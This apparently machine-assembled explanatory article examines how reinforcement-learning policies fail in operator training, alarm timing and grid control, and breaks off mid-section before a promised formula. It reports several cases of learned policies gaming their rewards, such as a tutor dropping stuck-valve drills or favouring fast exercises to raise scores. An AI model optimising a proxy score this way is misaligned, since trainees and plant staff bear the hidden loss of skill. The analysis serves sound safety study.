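# Reinforcement learning in operator training and safety support: what can go wrong with learned policies

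## What a learned policy is and where it meets the operator

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action. Researchers and companies have tried such policies in many kinds of hazardous work, including chemical processing, aviation and intensive care. Each of these systems has an operator, the person responsible for it while it runs, who may be a control-room operator, a pilot, an air traffic controller or a clinician. The operator usually remains after a policy is introduced. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) notes that in the chemical industry, people still typically operate or supervise the process. The policy's effect on safety therefore depends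 a good deal on how it assists, influences or replaces the operator.

### Holding the pressure in a tank

Suppose a pump feeds a tank whose pressure should stay at 30 kilopascals (kPa). Every few seconds, an operator or a controller has to decide whether to speed the pump up, slow it down or leave it alone. Nian, Liu and Huang (2020), in *A review On reinforcement learning*, worked on nearly the same problem with a pilot-scale pump rig, but they controlled the pump's output pressure. Their numbers fit the tank example well enough to illustrate the vocabulary.

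The *state* is the information the decision is based on. On the rig it was a single number, the gap between the measured pressure and the target, in whole kPa from −20 to 20. The *action* was a change in pump speed, in whole steps from −10 to +10. The *reward* is a number that scores each action by its result, as a stand-in for what the designers want. Here it was minus the square of the remaining gap, minus the size of the speed change, with a floor at −200. Only a perfect hold with no change in pump speed earned the maximum score, zero. The *policy* gives an action for each of the 41 states.

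Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It maximises a discounted sum,

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The rig used γ = 0.9 and one decision every five seconds. A penalty that comes ten steps later therefore counts for about 35 percent of its face value, and one that comes 44 steps later, after 3 minutes and 40 seconds, for less than 1 percent. If overfilling the tank did its damage half an hour afterwards, a policy with this discount would in effect ignore it.

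The learning itself is bookkeeping. The program keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, and the entry estimates the discounted sum that follows from taking that action there. After each try it corrects the entry:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next state − old estimate)

The learning rate α sets how much one experience changes an entry in the table. In a small worked example with five states and three actions, Nian and colleagues start the pressure at 15 kPa, with a target of 30 kPa and every entry at zero. The program happens to slow the pump by 10. Pressure falls to 7.4 kPa, the reward is −200, the minimum, and with α = 0.7 the entry becomes −140. After a great many tries, the three entries for that state are −66 for slowing down, −59 for holding and −48 for speeding up. The policy therefore speeds up the pump, though nobody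 told the program that this raises the pressure, and the pressure rises to 25.6 kPa.

Training with the full table took 2,000,000 steps. Nian and colleagues equate this with about 23 days of continuous running, which is correct if each step takes one second. At five seconds a step, it would take about 116 days. Either is far too long for training on a working plant, so they fitted a crude formula for the rig and did the initial training on that.

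### Learned, written, fixed and computed rules

Other kinds of rule could control the same tank. With a written procedure, a person can read what to do when the pressure passes a given value, ask why, and notice when the procedure does not fit the circumstances. A fixed controller calculates its response automatically. The most common type is the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which adds three terms: the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, each multiplied by a constant that an engineer has set.

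People easily confuse a computed policy with a learned one because the two look similar from the outside. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes a toy plant whose state is a temperature and a concentration. When the temperature is medium, high coolant flow has a 90 percent chance of lowering it and a 10 percent chance of leaving it unchanged because of a disturbance. If engineers know all such probabilities, they can find the best action in every state without trial and error. They use dynamic programming, which recalculates the value of each state from the values of its neighbours until the values stop changing. But the work grows exponentially with the number of variables, and a distillation column may have hundreds. Model predictive control, the established advanced method in the chemical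 industry, avoids solving for every state by using the model to plan a short way ahead, acting, and then planning again.

RL learns from experience of a plant and needs no explicit model of it. A trained policy responds almost instantly because the heavy computation was done during training. However, Nian and colleagues expect no policy trained in a simulator to outperform a predictive controller built on the same simulator, provided that the controller finds the true optimum. They also think it nearly impossible to work out why a neural-network policy does what it does, and they warn that it may behave very differently at two nearby operating points. This makes it hard to approve a policy by testing it, because good behaviour at 30 kPa and 32 kPa does not guarantee good behaviour at 31 kPa.

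Some uses of RL are a compromise, because what reaches the plant is something a person can read. RL can tune the three constants of a PID controller, which Nian and colleagues suggest as a gentle first step for industry, or it can optimise an operating recipe, as in *Optimizing Operation Recipes*.

### Where the learning takes place

Most industrial training has to start in a simulator, because errors there hurt nobody, but the policy also learns the simulator's mistakes. Nian and colleagues show how bad this can get with a simple system whose output is u₁² + u₂ + 6, with inputs u₁ and u₂. They take three measurements and fit the formula 4u₁ + 2u₂, which matches all three exactly and so passes the usual check of whether a model reproduces the data. A policy trained on the fitted formula earned a total reward of −150 there and −6,255 on the real system.

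Offline RL learns a policy from logs of what operators or older controllers did, without touching the plant during training. Training has to estimate the value of actions that nobody in the logs took. Some of these estimates are too favourable, and training steers the policy towards those actions, with no new data to correct the error. One remedy that Bloor and colleagues describe, conservative Q-learning, deliberately assigns unfavourable values to actions outside the logs. The problem is probably worst with logs from a well-run plant, because competent operators leave few examples of what follows a dangerous action.

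Learning on the live system escapes both problems at the price of making the errors for real.

Whatever the source, engineers can freeze the policy before use or let it go on learning. A frozen policy has the advantage that it stays the same after testing, while one that keeps learning can adjust to a worn valve or a damaged wing. Van Gelder, Klaassen and colleagues (2021), in *Safe-by-Design in Engineering*, describe this trade-off in flight control, where adaptation makes an aircraft safer in situations that the designers did not foresee, but learning from experience brings its own risk. They add that the airworthiness rules of the time were not written for adaptive systems, so regulators had work to do before they could certify one.

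### Four roles

A learned policy can relate to the operator in four ways, which differ in how much the policy decides and in how a bad decision can lead to an injury.

A learned policy can *train* the operator by picking the next exercise, hint or difficulty level. This kind of policy has no connection to any real tank. But suppose it drops the stuck-valve drill because trainees score poorly on it and its reward depends on their scores. The omission has no effect for months, until a valve sticks and an operator who has never practised the response loses a minute working it out while the pressure climbs.

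A learned policy can *time the warning*. The operator still chooses what to do, but the policy influences when the operator starts to think about it. A late warning may not leave enough time for the right response, and overly frequent warnings may cause the operator to miss the one that matters. Nian and colleagues sketch a version of this role in which RL assigns each alarm a value, so that software can rank the alarms and suppress those below a threshold. An alarm wrongly valued below that threshold would not reach the operator.

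The policy can *recommend the step*. The operator must then carry out a bad decision for it to take effect, but this is a safeguard only to the extent that the operator has the time, knowledge and willingness to disagree. An operator who accepts "raise pump speed" from a system that has been right all year is not careless in the ordinary sense.

Or it can *act*, in which case the pump speeds up and only equipment can protect the people near the tank from a bad decision. The operator may be watching but is poorly placed to step in. Van Gelder and colleagues mention aircraft accidents in which automation had kept the pilot so far from the primary task that switching it off did not help, because the pilot no longer understood the situation.

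Some systems move from advising operators to controlling equipment. Google's software for cooling its data centres at first only recommended settings, but by 2018, after engineers had added safety modifications, it controlled the cooling directly. (Nian and colleagues count this as RL, but they say in a footnote that this is an assumption, because the company had mentioned only machine learning.) Such a move removes the person between the system's output and the equipment. Results from the advisory period are then limited evidence of how the system will perform alone, since operators may have been filtering out the bad advice.

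### The layers around the policy

Engineers protect hazardous plants with several layers, each of which should stop an accident that got past the one before, so that safety does not depend on any one decision being right. Suppose the controller aims to keep the tank at 30 kPa. At 36 kPa, an alarm sounds and the operator responds. At 40 kPa, an interlock, which is an independent automatic function, stops the pump regardless of what the operator or the controller is doing. At 44 kPa, a relief valve opens mechanically. If the tank still leaks, a wall around it holds the contents.

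*Safety Controls, Alarms, and Interlocks As IPLs*, a 2013 conference paper, describes how the industry sorts instrumented protection layers into controls, alarms, interlocks and safety instrumented systems. Safety instrumented systems detect a process going out of control and return it to a safe state. Purdue University's teaching slides call them the "Last Line of Defense" and separate them from the basic control system. Alarms differ from the others because they do not act on the tank. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* (2013) notes that the response to an alarm, unlike that of a relief valve, is a manual action open to human error, and that safety practitioners struggle over how much credit to give it.

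Policies that train, warn or recommend all work through this alarm-and-response layer, whose reliability was already the hardest to establish. A policy that acts belongs to the control layer, often one level above the machinery. Nian and colleagues report that plant managers often forbid even model predictive control to move the actuators and let it send targets to PID controllers instead. A learned policy can take the same place. The interlock ought to stay outside the policy's control, because its whole value is that it does not depend on the policy.

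Layer of protection analysis can estimate this risk. *LOPA*, a 2012 safety column from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes it as a simplified method that uses order-of-magnitude estimates and considers one pair of cause and consequence at a time. As an example with invented figures, if the tank's control layer loses control of the pressure once in ten years, the alarm response fails one time in 10, and the interlock and relief valve each fail one time in 100, multiplying these rates gives one rupture in a million years.

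The multiplication holds only if the layers fail independently, and a learned policy can break that independence without anyone noticing. Suppose one policy sets the pump speed and times the warnings, using the same pressure gauge for both. If the gauge sticks at 30, the policy overfills the tank and gives no warning, so the alarm layer provides no protection against that fault and the estimated risk rises tenfold. If the interlock uses the same gauge, the estimate rises another hundredfold. The policy can also change how often the later layers have to act. If the old controller drove the pressure up to the alarm point once in ten years and the policy does so every month, the risk is 120 times higher, even with every other layer in perfect working order.

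### Recurring sources of error

Some faults turn up again and again, whatever the plant.

Training maximises the reward as written, so a policy can neglect anything the designers left out. Nian and colleagues note that if the reward does not penalise changes in pump speed, the policy may change the speed continually in response to noise and wear out the equipment. Their own reward includes that penalty but has other gaps that would matter on a real tank. It has a floor of −200, set for numerical reasons, so a pressure 15 kPa too high scores the same as one that bursts the vessel. The program also calculates the reward only at the end of each five-second interval, so a pressure spike that comes and goes within an interval is not penalised.

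*Unsafe exploration.* Van Gelder and colleagues point out that a program learning by trial and error must make mistakes before it can learn from them, but the mistakes must stay small enough for the learning to continue. The standard mathematical treatment caps the *expected* total of violations. A cap of one violation per hundred episodes (an episode is one training run from start to reset) would still allow a tank to rupture once every hundred episodes on average. Bloor and colleagues observe that process plants typically need their limits to hold at every time step, during training as well as afterwards, whereas standard methods mostly offer limits that hold on average for the finished policy.

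*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in training and those in use. On the pump rig, training targets were drawn from a bell curve centred on 30 kPa. Nian and colleagues then tested the policy at 35 and 5 kPa, and they describe its performance at the low target as significantly worse. The mean squared error was only modestly higher, at 15.5 against 14.2, though an average can hide much poor behaviour after the pressure has settled. The policy did worse because the pump responds differently at low pressure, and the corrections it had learned suited the upper range.

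Sensors measure only part of what matters, so some of the system's state is hidden. A gauge reading of 30 kPa could mean that the pressure is 30 kPa or that the gauge is stuck. The usual approach is to assign each possibility a probability and choose the action with the highest average reward. Nian and colleagues give an example with two hidden conditions, which have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. One action earns a reward of 2 in the unlikely condition and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.4. The other earns 1 in the likely condition and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.8. The policy chooses the second action, which is wrong one time in five. This is the best policy given the information, but that error rate is a serious problem if the unlikely condition is a blocked vent.

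### Events too rare to learn from

Accidents are rare, and trial and error needs trials. Suppose that a hazardous event occurs on average once in 100,000 episodes and that training runs for 50,000. The probability that training never contains the event is

(1 − 1/100,000)^50,000 ≈ e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61

So the policy more likely than not never encountered the event in training, in which case its response will be a side effect of what it learned from other situations. The average reward does not show this. Training would need about 300,000 episodes to have a 95 percent chance of including the event at least once.

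Experiencing a bad outcome once may not be enough to change the policy, either. Late in training on the pump rig, the learning rate was down to 0.001. In the small table from before, speeding up had a value of −48 and holding had −59. If speeding up now led for the first time to the worst outcome in the table, with the full penalty of −200, the correction would move −48 only to about −48.3. Speeding up would still be the preferred action, and it would take 34 such outcomes in a row to change that.

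Designers can make up for the rarity of emergencies by starting many simulator episodes during one. But they have to anticipate the emergency, and the simulator has to be accurate in conditions where measurements from the real plant are scarcest.

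## Training people: choosing exercises and playing the opponent

Operators also get little experience with rare events. A control-room operator may work for years without seeing a stuck valve or a loss of cooling, so most of the practice has to come from a simulator, where hours are limited and an instructor decides how to use them. A teaching policy makes that decision instead. RL can also control the opponent in an exercise, such as the enemy aircraft in an air combat simulator. In either role, a policy's bad choices do harm only later, when the trainee is on the job.

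### How a teaching policy chooses an exercise

The tank's state could be read from a gauge, but a trainee's skill can't be, so a tutoring program has to estimate it from the trainee's answers. The answers are unreliable evidence, because trainees sometimes make mistakes on material they know or guess correctly on material they don't.

One standard method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, keeps a probability that the trainee knows each rule and corrects it after every answer. Tithi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding for Cognitive Engagement in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, used it in a tutor for a university logic course. They assumed a 10 percent chance of a slip and a 30 percent chance of a lucky guess. Suppose the tutor gives a student an even chance of knowing a rule. After a correct answer, the probability becomes

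(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

A wrong answer would have lowered the estimate to 0.125. The method then raises the estimate by 1 percent of the remaining gap to certainty, because the student may have learned something from the attempt. It does not lower the estimate as time passes, so a rule the student mastered in March still counts as mastered in September.

The action is the next exercise. This tutor could offer a problem to solve unaided, a *guided* example with missing justifications to fill in, or a *buggy* example with errors to find and correct. Tithi and colleagues tried two ways of choosing. In the first, the tutor chose at random between an unaided problem and an example. When it chose an example, a simple rule gave buggy ones to students whose skill estimates were ahead of past students' and guided ones to those behind. In the second, an RL policy chose among all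 three exercises using 74 numbers, including skill estimates, time spent and requests for hints.

The reward causes most of the trouble. Tithi and colleagues defined it as

reward = test score × (1 − problem time)

where the test score is the student's average on the tests at the end of each level and at the end of the course, and the problem time is the time spent on the current problem, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Much of the test score arrives long after the choices that produced it, so training has to work out which of them deserve the credit. The data held 1,570 choices but came from only 103 students, which means only 103 sets of final results to learn from.

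Multiplying the test score by one minus the problem time can also favor fast exercises that lead to lower scores. Suppose a slow exercise, with a problem time of 0.6, leads to a test score of 80, and a fast one, with a problem time of 0.2, leads to 72. The slow exercise earns a reward of 80 × 0.4 = 32, and the fast one earns 72 × 0.8 = 57.6, nearly twice as much. A policy trained on this reward would choose the fast exercise even though it leads to a test score eight points lower.

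### Practising on simulated trainees

Few training schools have even 103 comparable students, and RL often needs thousands of episodes. Developers therefore often write a program that simulates the trainee, with a formula that raises its skills after each exercise. Hallmark (2026) trained policies this way in *PedagoReLearn*, each on 2,000 simulated courses. The simulated learner had a mastery level from 0 to 3 for each concept and never forgot anything. The policy could teach, quiz or review. It lost 1 point for every step and 0.2 for a wrong quiz answer, and gained 1 for a correct answer and 500 when the learner had mastered every concept.

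The trained policies reached full mastery in 25 or 26 steps on average, against 37 for a fixed rotation of teaching, quizzing and reviewing. The size of this advantage is doubtful, because the results for a policy that chose at random are identical to those for the fixed rotation and don't vary between runs, as a random policy's results should. Under the trained policies, quizzes rose from a third of all steps to between 36 and 39 percent, and reviews fell to about 30 percent. This small shift is to be expected, because quizzes were the only exercise with an immediate bonus and reviewing has little purpose for a learner who cannot forget.

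More training would not correct this, because the policy would only fit the simulated learner more closely, including the simulation's errors. With real trainees, it would still schedule too few reviews, and they would forget the material.

A better model of the learner helps a policy choose exercises. In 1972 the psychologist Richard Atkinson taught German vocabulary with a model that gave each word one of three conditions: unlearned, temporarily learned (and so liable to be forgotten) or permanently learned. The policy chose words to maximise how many the students would still know on a later test. Students taught this way did 108 percent better than students who practised words at random, while students who chose their own words did 53 percent better.

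Vocabulary is unusually easy to model, though, because learning one word hardly affects learning the next, and psychologists have studied memory for word lists for more than a century. Nobody has an equally good model of how a person learns to diagnose a failing cooling system. Some researchers therefore test a policy on several different models of the learner before using it, but even this can fail. In a tutor for fractions, a policy that looked better than the baseline under several models did no better with real students, who differed from the students in the earlier data and saw the problems in a different order.

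The alternative is to learn from real people as they take the course. *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* describes a scheduler for online courses that starts with no existing course data. It compared favourably with two other ways of assigning work when the researchers considered learning gains, the number of assignments and dropout together. However, the first learners get poorly chosen lessons until the scheduler has enough data to choose better ones. This is tolerable in an online course but harder to accept when the learners will go on to run a chemical plant.

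### Whether trainees learn more

By the end of 2018, researchers had run about 40 controlled experiments with real learners that compared an RL-based teaching policy with another way of ordering the material. This count defines RL broadly and includes work that fitted a model to student data and then optimised against it. In 21 of the experiments, at least one RL policy significantly beat every alternative. In four more, the RL policy helped only the weaker students. Another four had mixed results, ten found no significant difference, and in one the alternative did better.

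This record is less impressive than it looks because most of the successful experiments compared RL with weak alternatives. Researchers counted 24 experiments as successes for this comparison, including those that helped only weaker students. Of these, 17 compared RL only with random ordering or with other RL policies that nobody had shown to be good. Only 6 of the less successful experiments had such weak baselines. Random ordering is sometimes reasonable because it spreads out practice, but no competent instructor would plan a simulator course that way.

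The subject matter also made a large difference. RL beat the alternatives in 11 of 14 experiments with flashcard-like material, such as foreign vocabulary. It did fairly well at choosing the type of exercise for fixed content, such as whether to show a worked solution or set a problem. But no experiment found a clear advantage when the topics depended on one another. Most operator training is of this kind, since a trainee who does not understand a normal start-up can hardly learn to recognise an abnormal one. RL also succeeded more often with beginners, whose starting points are alike, and this is discouraging for the refresher training of experienced operators.

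Tithi and colleagues compared RL with a simple adaptive rule as well as with random choice, which makes their trial a better test than most. Among the 113 students who finished the course, the average final test score was 65.7 out of 100 with random choice, 72.3 with the simple rule and 72.5 with the RL policy. Both adaptive groups scored significantly higher than the random group but did not differ significantly from each other. Tithi and colleagues conclude that the benefit may come mainly from adaptation itself rather than from the particular algorithm.

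However, the score combines accuracy, speed and solution length, and accuracy alone did not differ significantly between the groups. Some of the gain may therefore be in speed, which is useful in a control room only if the response is also correct.

The RL policy also gave buggy examples in only 4 percent of its exercises, compared with 33 percent under random choice. Guided examples made up 60 percent of the policy's exercises. Tithi and colleagues suspect that the time term in the reward caused this, and they suggest that the policy may have missed a kind of practice whose benefits appear later. The final test came immediately after training, so it could not show whether buggy examples have delayed benefits. Giving so few of them would be a problem in operator training, because a large part of diagnosing a fault is finding the error in something that looks almost right.

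Military training has produced a larger data set but weaker evidence. For *Enhancing Learning Outcomes Through Adaptive Remediation with GIFT*, Spain, Rowe and colleagues (2019) built a 90-minute online course on counterinsurgency doctrine with an open-source framework for tutoring software. Although the subject was military, the learners were 533 paid online workers, and the analysis covers only 483 of them because a system error lost the other scores. Whenever a learner missed a question, the program randomly selected one of four responses: having the learner reread the text, highlight the relevant passage or write an explanation, or only telling them the answer was wrong. The question then appeared again.

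Average scores rose from 4.35 to 8.68 out of 12. Because there was no control group and everyone also watched the instructional videos, it is impossible to tell how much of this gain came from the remedies. The study also did not test RL. Every choice was random, in order to collect varied data from which RL could later learn.

Writing an explanation was the most effective remedy. Spain and colleagues describe learners as 3.58 times more likely to answer correctly after it than after no remedy, but 3.58 is an odds ratio, and reading it as a ratio of probabilities exaggerates the effect. Their regression seems to imply that about 60 percent answered correctly on the next attempt with no remedy, 72 percent after rereading, 82 percent after highlighting and 84 percent after writing an explanation. Highlighting did nearly as well as writing and took much less time.

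Spain, Rowe and colleagues (2022), in *A reinforcement learning approach to adaptive remediation in online training*, used RL to derive policies from recorded data. The best policies moved learners to less demanding remedies as the course went on, which matched a pattern in the data: writing explanations became less effective over the session. Learners may have needed less help by then, or they may have tired of writing explanations for a flat eight dollars. If they were tired, the policy had adapted to fatigue in online workers, and it would give a trainee operator easier work for a reason unrelated to learning. Recorded data cannot easily separate these possibilities, and only a trial with trainees would show whether the policy teaches them better.

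### Which simulator trainers use RL

Several adaptive trainers for simulators appeared in 2025 and 2026. Some of their developers call them AI, but a trainer can adapt to a trainee without RL.

*AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an RL coach that assists learners in a drone-racing simulator. The coach adjusts its help to the physical situation and to an estimate of the learner's skill, a number between 0 and 1. In the trial, 33 people in three groups flew up to 15 laps each, which took around 40 minutes. The researchers measured skill by lap times and by failures, meaning collisions or taking more than eight seconds to pass a gate. Learners also rated the adaptive coach higher on satisfaction and on leaving them in control. Such ratings are useful because trainees may resist a coach that keeps interfering, but people can enjoy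 a session and remember little of it. A 40-minute session is also too short to show whether learners retain the skill.

The label "reinforcement learning" fits *A Personalized and Adaptive Intelligent Tutoring System for Psychomotor Learning* (2026) less clearly. Forty people learned to land a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, using a joystick and throttle. After the first phase, the system learned weights for its reward, which it applied in the second. But learning a reward differs from learning a policy, and a program can compute a policy from a learned reward if it has a model of the trainee. The study handles testing well. Everyone flew the last five trials manually, and only those trials counted towards final performance, so help from the system could not inflate the result.

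*Adaptive Training for Nautical Rules of the Road* (2026) compared two trainers that teach the rules for preventing collisions between ships. The adaptive trainer adjusts a single difficulty number according to the student's performance and uses it to set up the next scenario. This requires only an update rule, not RL. The 30 university students learned more with the adaptive trainer, but it also gave immediate feedback, while the other gave feedback only after a quiz. The feedback may have contributed as much to the better results as the adaptive difficulty did, and the researchers plan to study the two separately.

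*Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System* (2025) describes a system that used another kind of machine learning. A pre-trained classifier estimated the workload of novice military pilots, and the system set the difficulty of their flight tasks based on that estimate. Five pilots stayed at the same difficulty for several trials because the classifier's output hardly changed. An adaptive trainer can therefore stop adapting for some trainees while it works for others, and a group average would not reveal this.

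Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reported in October 2026 that the AI company Nuclearn and the simulator maker GSE Solutions will work together. They plan to give instructors tools that write scenarios from plain-language descriptions, summarise performance and adapt quizzes to the trainee. The announcement doesn't mention RL or include results from trainees. An adaptive quiz could use a rule as simple as the one in the maritime trainer.

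### High scores and a missing skill

An example with invented numbers shows how a policy can come to drop the stuck-valve drill. Suppose a trainee halfway through a control-room course has time for ten exercises in a session. They succeed at a routine pump start 90 percent of the time and at the stuck-valve drill 40 percent of the time, and each attempt at the drill raises their success rate on it by 10 percentage points. The reward is the number of successes in the session.

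Ten routine starts: 10 × 0.9 = 9.0

Seven routine starts and three drills: 7 × 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 7.8

The policy drops the stuck-valve drills, even though the mixed session would have raised the trainee's chance of handling a stuck valve from 40 to 70 percent. If half of that gain fades over three months and a valve then sticks in the plant, a trainee who had the mixed session handles it 55 percent of the time, while one trained without the drills handles it 40 percent of the time. The trainee without the drills therefore fails 60 percent of the time instead of 45, so the interlock has to stop the pump a third more often for this fault. Yet in the training records, that trainee has a score of 90 percent, and the one from the mixed session has 78.

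A delayed test can reverse the policy's choice only if it is worth enough points. In this example, the drills lower the session score by 1.2 points and raise the chance of passing a stuck-valve test three months later by 0.15. The test would have to be worth at least 1.2 / 0.15 = 8 points, or eight times as much as an ordinary exercise.

Discounting increases the number of points a delayed test must be worth to affect the policy. Suppose the trainee does 120 more exercises before the test. With a discount factor of 0.99, which Tithi and colleagues used, the test keeps only 0.99^120 ≈ 0.30 of its value, so it has to be worth about 27 points. With 0.9, which Hallmark used, it would have to be worth about two and a half million. A designer could therefore include a delayed test in the reward and find that it had no effect on the policy.

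Rewarding improvement instead of raw scores would lead the policy to choose the drills again, since they are the only exercises on which the trainee improves. It would also encourage cramming. Three attempts in a row tend to raise a score faster than three attempts a week apart, because the trainee forgets less in between, but psychologists have known since the nineteenth century that people remember more when practice is spread out. A reward that stops at the end of the session does not include this benefit.

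### Habits that fit the simulator or the opponent

A trainee can also thoroughly learn something that is wrong outside the simulator. In the drone-racing trial, learners controlled only roll and yaw, while the simulator handled pitch and thrust to keep them from tiring. That is reasonable in a short experiment, but a pilot who gets faster this way has had no practice with the throttle and may have got used to having it controlled automatically.

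Trainees can pick up similar habits from a process simulator's timing. Suppose a simulated valve moves within two seconds, and trainees learn to repeat the command if nothing has happened after three. If the real valve takes ten, operators with that habit will send the command several times and overshoot. Ordinary courses have this problem too, but a teaching policy can make it worse because it favours whatever exercises raise the score, including those where trainees do better because they have learned the simulator's timing.

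A learned opponent adds the habits of a particular adversary to an exercise. In an air combat simulator, the opponent's state might include the position, speed and heading of both aircraft, its actions are manoeuvres, and its reward depends on winning. It can train against scripted aircraft or copies of itself. Instructors would value one because people soon learn to predict a scripted opponent, and because skilled pilots who can play the enemy are expensive.

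But a learned opponent also has regularities. Suppose it turns left in nine out of ten engagements because that worked in its training, and that a trainee who guesses the turn correctly wins. A trainee who always expects a left turn then wins 90 percent of the time. Another, who waits to see which way the aircraft turns, wins 70 percent of the time against any opponent. The first looks like the better pilot in the simulator. Against a human who turns left only half the time, however, the first wins 50 percent of engagements, while the second still wins 70 percent.

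Rewarding the opponent only for winning also suits teaching poorly. Such an opponent may beat a novice every time, which gives the novice little to learn from. It may also win in ways no human pilot could, for example by reacting instantly or using position data unavailable to a real aircraft. Trainees would then practise defences against unrealistic tactics and neglect those they might actually meet. An opponent meant for teaching needs limits on its information and reaction time, and a reward that depends on how much the trainee learns.

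Victories by a learned agent are weak evidence for its use in training, because a pilot who trains against it might still not improve. A contest with an expert pilot measures how well the agent fights. Researchers have also given software the licensing tests meant for air traffic controllers, which again measures the software's performance. Flying the agent in a real aircraft, with a safety pilot ready to take over, would test whether its skill survives outside the simulator. Instructors can watch the agent and judge whether it behaves believably.

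To find out, trainers would need one group of trainees to practise against the learned opponent and another against the usual scripted one. Both groups would then face an opponent that neither had met, ideally some weeks later. The trainee in the example who always expected a left turn would do badly on that test, even if their earlier record was good.

### Delayed tests, instructors and fixed minimums

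Delayed tests measure forgetting most directly, and Atkinson's vocabulary experiment shows that a policy can choose exercises to improve scores on them. However, if each test comes three months after the training, the policy gets at most four rounds of feedback a year, and only from trainees who are still available. A training school may therefore do better to use delayed tests to check the policy and keep them out of the reward. The check is imprecise when there are few trainees, but it does not require working out which of 120 exercises led to a result. The test should also differ from the practice, for example by using another simulator, an unfamiliar fault or a new opponent. Otherwise it will favour the same habits that the training created.

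Instructors can approve each session before it starts. They know which emergencies matter and may notice that an exercise teaches a bad habit, but omissions are harder for them to spot. Each session of routine starts looks sensible by itself, and the missing drill becomes apparent only over months. Next to each session the policy proposes, instructors therefore need to see how often the trainee has practiced each emergency and when they last attempted it. A reason for the proposal would also help. Tithi and colleagues could explain their simple rule's choices from its skill estimates, but they found the RL policy harder to interpret. Since the two taught about equally well, the simple rule would be the better choice where an instructor must approve each session.

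The third safeguard is a fixed minimum number of emergency drills, which the policy cannot reduce to raise its score. These drills need not take much time. If trainees do ten exercises in each weekly session for half a year and practise each of 20 emergencies twice, the drills fill 40 of the 260 places, or about 15 percent, and the policy can choose the rest.

The logic tutor had such a rule. Each level had to include at least one unaided problem among its training exercises, and if the policy had chosen none by the third exercise, the program substituted one. Unaided problems made up 35 percent of the exercises in the RL group, hardly more than the one in three the rule guaranteed. The published figures do not show how often the program made this substitution, but without the rule the policy might have given far fewer unaided problems.

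A rule that sets a minimum number of drills for each emergency must also set their difficulty and spacing. Otherwise, a policy rewarded for scores would meet the minimum with the easiest version of each emergency, and it might schedule the two required drills back to back, when the second is almost sure to succeed. Instructors also have to revise the list of emergencies whenever the plant changes or an accident elsewhere reveals one that nobody had thought to include.

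## When to warn a power-grid operator

Training helps only if the operator notices an emergency in time, which usually depends on alarms. Alarms are easy to add, and each may be sensible by itself, but one fault can set off many of them. If a power line goes out of service, the electricity it carried moves to neighbouring lines, and several of those may pass their own alarm limits within minutes. The result can be an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them.

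Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 alarms arrive together, each takes the operator two minutes, and one is about a problem that will cause a blackout in ten minutes. The operator can get through five alarms in that time, so if nothing marks the important one, the chance of reaching it is one in four. The response to that alarm therefore fails three times in four, even though every alarm was correct, whereas the tank example assumed that it fails one time in 10.

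False alarms cause harm more slowly. If one alarm in 20 needs action, an operator who investigates them all does 19 useless checks for each useful one, and will reasonably start to check less carefully. Having very few alarms can also be a problem, because an operator who is rarely needed loses track of what the system is doing.

Alarms matter even more on a grid than at the tank, where stopping the pump was enough to make the tank safe. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), explains that an overloaded line can overheat and sag dangerously close to the ground. Automatic protection therefore disconnects the line, which makes it safe for anyone underneath. But its electricity then flows through the remaining lines and may overload them too, and a chain of such disconnections can black out a region. The operator has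 the best chance of preventing this before the protection acts.

### A competition that scored warnings

RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, started the "Learning to Run a Power Network" (L2RPN) competitions in 2019 to encourage researchers to try RL on grid control. The 2021 competition attracted 100 participants, who each submitted an agent, a program that chooses actions, to run a simulated grid. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a task added that year, in which the agent also had to warn a human operator when it was likely to fail. Marot and colleagues expected operators to stay in charge for the foreseeable future and reasoned that even an imperfect agent could earn trust if the operator knew when to take over.

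The grid was one third of a standard 118-node test network. Each scenario lasted one week, and the agent made a decision every five minutes, for a total of 2,016. It could switch lines in or out and rearrange the connections inside a substation, which cost little, or change the output of power stations, which cost more. It had over 70,000 switching actions to choose from.

A second program, the opponent, took one of ten lines out of service about once a day for two to eight hours, more often targeting heavily loaded lines. Any line that stayed overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnected automatically. If any demand for electricity went unmet, the scenario ended as a failure. The agent received the complete current state of the grid and could simulate an action before taking it, but it had no advance information about the attacks.

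### The attention budget and the warning window

Marot and colleagues represented the operator's attention as a budget. Each alarm cost 1 point. The budget recovered by 1.5 points a day and could never exceed 3:

after an alarm: new budget = old budget − 1

after a step without an alarm: new budget = old budget + 1.5/288, up to 3

where 288 is the number of five-minute steps in a day. An agent without enough budget for an alarm could not send one. It could therefore send at most three alarms in quick succession, after which it had to wait 16 hours for the next. Starting from a full budget, it could send 13 in a week.

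An alarm counted as useful if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure, and 35 minutes was the ideal. Marot and colleagues considered anything later too late for an operator to study the problem, and anything earlier too unselective. The alarm also had to name one of three regions of the grid. An agent that got through the week without a failure received 100 points for its alarms, and one that failed without a useful warning received −200. For a failure with a useful warning, the printed formula is

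alarm score = 100 × (1 − |35 − m| / 25) × F

where m is the number of minutes between the alarm and the failure. The region factor F is 1 for the right region and 0.67 otherwise. If several alarms were useful, only the best one counted. The alarm score made up 30 percent of the total and the cost of running the grid the other 70 percent.

This formula does not match the published results. The code of Grid2Op, RTE's open-source grid simulator, includes a reward for alarms that squares the timing error:

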